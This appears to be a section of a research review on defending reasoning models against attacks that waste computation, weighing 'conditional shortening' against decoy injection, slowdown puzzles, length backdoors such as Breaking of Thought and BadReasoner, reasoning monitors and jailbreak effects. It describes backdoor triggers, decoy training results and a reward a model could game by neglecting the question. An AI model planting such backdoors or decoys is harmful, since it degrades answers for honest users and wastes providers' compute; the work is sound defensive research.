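A general length penalty applies to difficult exam questions as much as to puzzles written to waste computation, so training with it tends to lower accuracy most on hard problems. Conditional shortening would avoid that loss by training the model to reason briefly only on prompts that resemble attacks. Liu and colleagues suggested this defence but did not test it. None of the work cited here trains a model in exactly this way, though several experiments test parts of the idea.

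### The training objective

The operator needs a set A of attack prompts and a set B of honest ones, including hard ones. Training then adjusts the model to maximise

E_B[c − βD] − λ E_A[ℓ/L],

where E_A and E_B are averages over the two sets. For each response, *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *D* measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the original model, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and *L* is the most tokens allowed. The weights β and λ set the balance. The first part protects accuracy and behaviour on honest prompts, and the second penalises long reasoning on attack prompts.

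The defence works only if four things are true:

- Attack prompts share features that a model can learn.
- Hard honest prompts lack those features.
- The model also reasons briefly on kinds of attack that were missing from its training data.
- Accuracy, safety and other behaviour stay the same on everything else.

The formula shows what happens when hard honest prompts do have the same features. Take a group of prompts that the model can't tell apart, and let *a* be the share of them in the training data that are attacks. Suppose brief reasoning saves a fraction *s* of the maximum length on these prompts and lowers accuracy by *d*. If the two sets are equally large and we ignore *D*, brief reasoning earns the higher score whenever

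a > d / (d + λs).

With *d* and *s* both at 0.5 and λ at 1, the threshold is 50%. Training would therefore shorten the reasoning on a group that is 60% attacks, and the honest users in that group would lose half their correct answers.

Real traffic makes this worse. If attacks make up half of the training data but only 1% of requests, 98.5% of the prompts from that group come from honest users. The operator could weight the honest prompts to match real traffic. But with the same values, the model would shorten its reasoning only for prompts with a feature at least 99 times as common in attacks as in honest prompts, and a well-written puzzle may have no such feature.

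### What attack prompts have in common

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text that slows down a robot when placed in view of its camera. The text had to make the task seem to need more reasoning, because arbitrary text did not reliably lengthen the model's output. The most effective examples combined a scenario containing numbers, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a required format. Many honest prompts also make a task seem to need more reasoning, and a case study in an engineering ethics exam could contain all four elements.

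The paper also found that words such as "analysis" and "pseudocode" in the first 32 tokens of output help to predict a long response. The length predictor that Liu and colleagues trained needs no output. A defence therefore has some of the information it needs to keep a response short from the start. However, both signals predict length, which does not distinguish every attack from a legitimate prompt. DeepSeek-R1 reasons about as long on AIME problems as on some of the attack puzzles.

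Attacks also lengthen reasoning in different ways. ReasoningBomb uses short puzzles, *CODE* relies on contradictions between retrieved documents, and other attacks delete a premise or add a prefix that makes the model doubt its answer. A model that has learned to reason briefly about puzzles may not do the same when two news reports disagree.

Decoys are a more promising target, because the model can compare the planted task with what the user asked. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted a decoy into each prompt, along with an instruction that conflicted with the user's task. The decoys were AIME problems, programming tasks, logic puzzles and simpler exercises. They set out to measure lost accuracy, but also counted tokens.

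When the researchers added an AIME problem as a decoy to multiple-choice knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 941 to 4,928 tokens and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to below 1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average response shortened slightly, from 887 to 845 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 88.2%. A model can therefore encounter a decoy without reasoning longer and still answer most questions correctly, though the test can't show which part of Claude's training made the difference.

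### A model trained to ignore decoys

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then tried to train this resistance into four small open models. They took prompts from a public training set, inserted decoys of random types at random positions, and collected responses from three larger reasoning models. They used a judge model to select the responses that answered the user's question and ignored the decoy. They fine-tuned each small model on about 5,100 of these responses, then used 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses for preference training, which makes the better response in each pair more likely.

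The table shows average response lengths before and after both stages, with accuracy in brackets. The decoy columns average the results for AIME, programming and logic decoys. The "before" figures in those columns appear to come from a slightly different test, so small changes mean little.

| Model | Knowledge questions, no decoy | Knowledge questions, decoy | Tool use, no decoy | Tool use, decoy |
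|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,095 → 1,793 (80.3 → 79.7%) | 3,535 → 1,915 (16.5 → 60.6%) | 391 → 533 (56.4 → 53.6%) | 1,880 → 1,506 (39.1 → 46.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,790 → 1,784 (84.0 → 82.1%) | 2,895 → 2,181 (6.3 → 57.8%) | 402 → 498 (55.6 → 53.4%) | 1,776 → 1,053 (39.3 → 51.1%) |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 1,585 → 2,772 (63.2 → 65.3%) | 6,562 → 3,112 (31.3 → 39.0%) | 347 → 1,878 (32.9 → 31.9%) | 3,093 → 3,602 (20.7 → 22.6%) |
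| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2,183 → 10,819 (74.9 → 75.5%) | 6,318 → 12,141 (13.2 → 55.1%) | 1,434 → 2,586 (28.0 → 24.0%) | 3,170 → 3,751 (20.0 → 23.8%) |

Accuracy on non-attack prompts mostly stayed the same, falling by at most 4 points across four models and five benchmarks. However, all four models got slightly worse at tool use, by 1 to 4 points.

The training did much less to save compute. Responses to prompts with decoys became shorter in only 10 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Responses to honest prompts became at least 5% longer in 16 of the 20. The largest increase was on a test of comparing two answers, where DeepSeek-Llama-8B's average response grew from 417 to 3,889 tokens. Phi-4-mini-reasoning used more tokens after training on both honest and attacked prompts in every benchmark, so a provider that trained this model to resist decoys would have paid more for all its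 traffic.

The training data probably explains the longer responses. Larger models wrote most of the training examples and had to produce at least 500 tokens per example, which is more than three of the four small models averaged on a tool request. According to the researchers' description, every prompt also contained a decoy, so the model saw no honest examples that would have kept its responses at their usual length. Preference training alone left most honest responses close to their original length, but it gave almost no resistance to decoys.

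The objective above would address both problems by adding honest prompts and penalising length directly. The penalty would have to include the tokens in the reasoning trace, because the answer can look normal when the reasoning does not. In 75% of the distracted DeepSeek-R1 responses, the reasoning followed the decoy but this did not show in the final answer.

For Qwen3-8B, the training changed the reasoning itself. When the decoy was an AIME problem, the share of traces on knowledge questions that showed signs of distraction fell from 90% to 17%. The improvement was less consistent elsewhere. DeepSeek-Llama-8B still got only about 3% of the answer comparisons right when a decoy was present. The paper's summary table lists 56.6% for that model on instruction-following under attack, but the detailed results average 18.9%.

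These results are weak evidence about new attacks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on three of the decoy types used in training, and always placed the decoy in the middle of the prompt. Decoys at the end lowered the original models' accuracy by 60.4 points on average, compared with 52.5 points for decoys in the middle. Nobody tried to write decoys that the trained models would miss.

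### Other training-stage defences

Two of the efficiency methods in the survey of resource consumption threats by Zhang and colleagues could be useful for conditional shortening.

LAPO records the lengths of a model's correct responses and rewards the model for staying between the 30th and 70th percentiles of those lengths. The model then learns to set its own length budget for each problem. Like other rewards based on correct answers, this reward gives no direct guidance on puzzles that the model never solves.

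CoT-Valve finds a direction in the model's weights that controls reasoning length, so an operator can adjust the length without training a separate model for each setting. In principle, a service could use the short setting only for prompts that a detector flags. How well this confined shorter reasoning to attack prompts would depend on the detector, but the operator could correct a bad detector without retraining the model.

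The survey also describes adversarial training against a similar attack on computer vision. The attack fills an image with false detections, which an object detector then has to sort through. Training on such images raised the speed of detectors under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small NVIDIA computer and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.4%. This is direct evidence that training on resource attacks can restore speed with a modest loss of accuracy. But it is easier to tell false detections in the background of an image from real objects than to tell an attack puzzle from an exam problem.

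### Length tied to a trigger

Research on backdoors offers stronger evidence that training can make reasoning length depend on the prompt. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains a model to show only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

One of these attacks, Breaking of Thought, trains a model to shorten its reasoning only when the prompt contains a fixed trigger phrase. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned eight reasoning models on 400 examples each. In 40% of the examples, the prompt ended with "What do you think?" and the response had an empty reasoning trace. After training, the models skipped their reasoning on 97.6% to 100% of MATH-500 problems when the phrase was present, and still reasoned on at least 96.8% of them when it was absent.

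A few hundred examples are therefore enough to make a model reason briefly on some prompts and normally on others. The second figure, which the paper calls "clean accuracy", counts the prompts on which the model reasons, whether or not its answer is right, so it doesn't show that ordinary answers were as good as before.

*BadThink* and *BadReasoner* instead make the trace longer. The trigger in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an oddly worded instruction to check the reasoning. With one set of training examples, traces on MATH-500 became 11 to 18 times as long. In tests on two models, the attack still worked on every prompt when only 10% of the training examples contained the trigger.

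A 14-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy under the attack while reasoning 17 times as long, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 37%. Most of the extra length came from a long passage that the attackers had prepared and placed before the normal reasoning in the training examples. The models had learned to produce such a passage on cue, which is much simpler than judging how much reasoning a problem needs.

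In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) made the length of the reasoning trace adjustable by training models to add a round of checking for each copy of a keyword in the prompt. On MATH-500, responses from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 254 tokens without the keyword, 704 with one copy and 859 with two. About 20 training examples for each number of copies were enough. Models trained on one to three copies also produced longer traces for four.

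A model can learn a fixed trigger far more easily than it can learn to recognise attack prompts, because the trigger's words appear in every triggered example and in no others. Attack prompts have no such phrase in common. If all the training puzzles came from one generator, the model might learn that generator's style instead. It would then miss puzzles from a new generator and give short answers to honest users who write in a similar way.

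For comparison, Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model in *BadReasoner* on 300 ordinary examples, most with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning. It then averaged 272 tokens on MATH-500 and got 38% of a 100-problem sample right. The untouched model scored 93.6% in the length-training studies. The tests differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. The few hundred short traces probably shortened the model's reasoning on all prompts, which conditional shortening has to avoid.

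Such training can also be hard to undo. Yi and colleagues told the backdoored models to answer as concisely as possible, and later fine-tuned them again on 100 clean examples, but the trigger still lengthened the traces in both cases. Zhu and colleagues had a similar result with Breaking of Thought, where a repair method lowered the trigger's success rate only from 100% to 98.2%. A provider that discovers its model is giving short answers to the wrong prompts may therefore have to return to an earlier version.

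### Prompts with no answer

Some attack prompts pose problems that have no solution, and a model could learn to recognise such problems instead of searching until it reaches the token limit. This would be a narrower form of conditional shortening, and its definition wouldn't depend on the sender's intent. It would also help honest users who have mistyped a problem.

The training data would need pairs of possible and impossible problems that look alike. For example, fifteen people can't each shake hands with exactly seven others, but sixteen people can, with 16 × 7 / 2 = 56 handshakes in total. The two prompts differ by one number, so the model can't answer both correctly from the style of the question and has to learn to check whether the number of people times seven is even.

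Without such pairs, training could reward the model for giving up on any problem that looks difficult. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hard honest problems have no solution. A model that correctly rejects 90% of those 20 and wrongly rejects 5% of the other 980 would report "no solution" 67 times, and 49 of those replies would be wrong.

General training for brevity doesn't reliably teach this skill. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, it made one model slightly better at recognising unanswerable questions and a smaller model much worse. The text supplied with those questions lacked the information needed to answer them, and missing information is usually easier to notice than a hidden contradiction.

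Recognising impossible problems would also not stop attacks that use solvable ones, such as a Sudoku planted in a web page or any AIME problem. For these, the model has to decide that an answer isn't worth the computation, which depends on who is asking and why.

### Honest questions answered too briefly

Breaking of Thought suggests how much harm is done when a model skips reasoning on a prompt that needs it. With the trigger present, the eight models lost between 22% and 77% of their accuracy on MATH-500 and between 71% and 90% on the 2024 AIME. These models skipped the whole trace. A model that only shortened its reasoning would lose less accuracy, but probably still lose the most on the hardest questions.

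Zhu and colleagues also tested a gentler method, Monitoring of Thought, in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the trace every 200 tokens and ends it once the reasoning looks sufficient. Across four DeepSeek models, the method removed 69% to 74% of the tokens on MATH-500 and 55% to 69% on the AIME, and accuracy did not fall on either. The average saving was about half once the monitor's cost was included.

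This makes length depend on the progress of the reasoning instead of the appearance of the prompt, so the system doesn't need to recognise an attack. It could still fail on attack puzzles, which Zhu and colleagues did not test, because the trace may never look sufficient if the model never finds an answer. The monitor would need a second rule to stop reasoning that seems hopeless, and that rule could also stop work on a legitimate prompt shortly before it succeeds.

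### Attack-like text as a weapon

Conditional shortening would give attackers a new way to cause harm. Someone who controls a web page could add a puzzle that looks like an attack, so that the defended model reasons briefly about the whole prompt. The page would waste little compute, but users who asked difficult questions about it would get worse answers. They might not notice, because a wrong answer can still sound confident.

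Text alone can already suppress reasoning in undefended models. Zhu and colleagues optimised a short string of tokens on ten problems, and adding it to 490 others made four DeepSeek models skip their reasoning on 92% to 98% of them. Finding the string required access to model weights, but strings optimised on two models also worked on other models of the same family in at least 73% of cases. Conditional shortening could make suppressing reasoning easier, since an attacker might need only an ordinary puzzle to trigger it.

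For indirect attacks, the remedy is to train the model to ignore the decoy and still reason at normal length about the user's question. Zhang, Xu and colleagues rewarded this behaviour, and their results suggest that accuracy under attack can recover substantially. With a reward based only on token count, a model could score as well by neglecting the question as by ignoring the decoy. The training data should therefore include hard questions about pages with decoys, and the reward should depend on correctness as well as length.

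No such remedy exists for direct attacks, where the puzzle is the whole request. But in that case only the attacker gets the short answer, so shortening the reasoning harms no one else.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. If a model works out during its reasoning that a request is harmful, then shortening the reasoning could make jailbreaks easier. An attacker could add a puzzle to a harmful request so that the model reasons less about both.

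The evidence on reasoning length and refusals is mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that some models refused less often after length training, which fits this concern.

Zhu and colleagues report a contrary result. They changed their monitor's instructions so that it ended a trace when the reasoning became risky. The table shows how often harmful requests from two benchmarks succeeded.

| Model | StrongReject: without → with monitor | HarmBench: without → with monitor |
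|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 81.5% → 1.9% | 86.0% → 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.6% → 1.0% | 63.0% → 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 38.7% → 0.0% | 46.5% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 34.5% → 0.3% | 46.0% → 4.0% |

The improvement is large, but shorter reasoning may not be the cause. The monitor is a separate model that stops the reasoning when it classifies the content as harmful. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have needed to stop other traces at similar points regardless of their content. Conditional shortening would stop the reasoning when a prompt resembles a compute attack, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

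The two sets of results are compatible, because reasoning can help a model notice that a request is harmful but can also lead it towards a harmful answer. A provider should therefore add harmful requests that contain attack-like text to the honest set B, with a refusal as the correct answer. This would penalise a model that stopped refusing when it reasoned less, but the provider would still have to test the model on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

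### An adequate test

A proper test would compare four versions of one model: the original, one fine-tuned on honest prompts alone, one trained with a general length penalty, and one trained with conditional shortening. The version trained on honest prompts is needed because fine-tuning can change response lengths by itself, as the decoy experiment and *BadReasoner* both suggest. Comparing the last two versions would show whether training on attack examples has any benefit over a general length penalty.

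Each attack prompt should be paired with an honest prompt on which the original model reasons for about as long. On DeepSeek-R1, AIME problems are a good match in length for the attack prompts from ReasoningBomb's 512-token setting. If training shortened responses by 70% on the attack prompts and 60% on the paired honest prompts, the model would have learned little more than to reason briefly. The honest prompts should also include code, long documents, tool use and problems that contain accidental mistakes.

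The test must be large enough to detect a moderate loss. If the original model answers 60% of the hard problems correctly, detecting a fall to 55% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 independent answers from each model. An exam of 30 problems is too small, since each problem changes the score by more than 3 points.

To test generalisation, the researchers should leave whole families of attacks out of the training data. They could train on puzzles and decoys, for example, and test on contradictory documents and missing premises. A random split of puzzles from one generator would mostly test whether the model recognises that generator.

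An attacker should then be allowed to adapt. For ReasoningBomb, this means training a new length predictor on the defended model and using it to retrain the puzzle generator, with at least as much effort as Liu and colleagues spent on the original. The researchers should report how many tokens the model generates on the new puzzles and how much the retraining costs. A second attacker should try to use attack-like text to make the model answer legitimate questions badly or comply with harmful requests.

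Finally, the researchers should compare conditional shortening with a plain token cap. They can set the cap so that attack prompts use the same average compute under both defences, then count the correct answers each defence loses on hard honest prompts. The cap needs no training data and applies equally to new and old attacks, so conditional shortening is worthwhile only if it preserves clearly more of those answers after the attacker has adapted.
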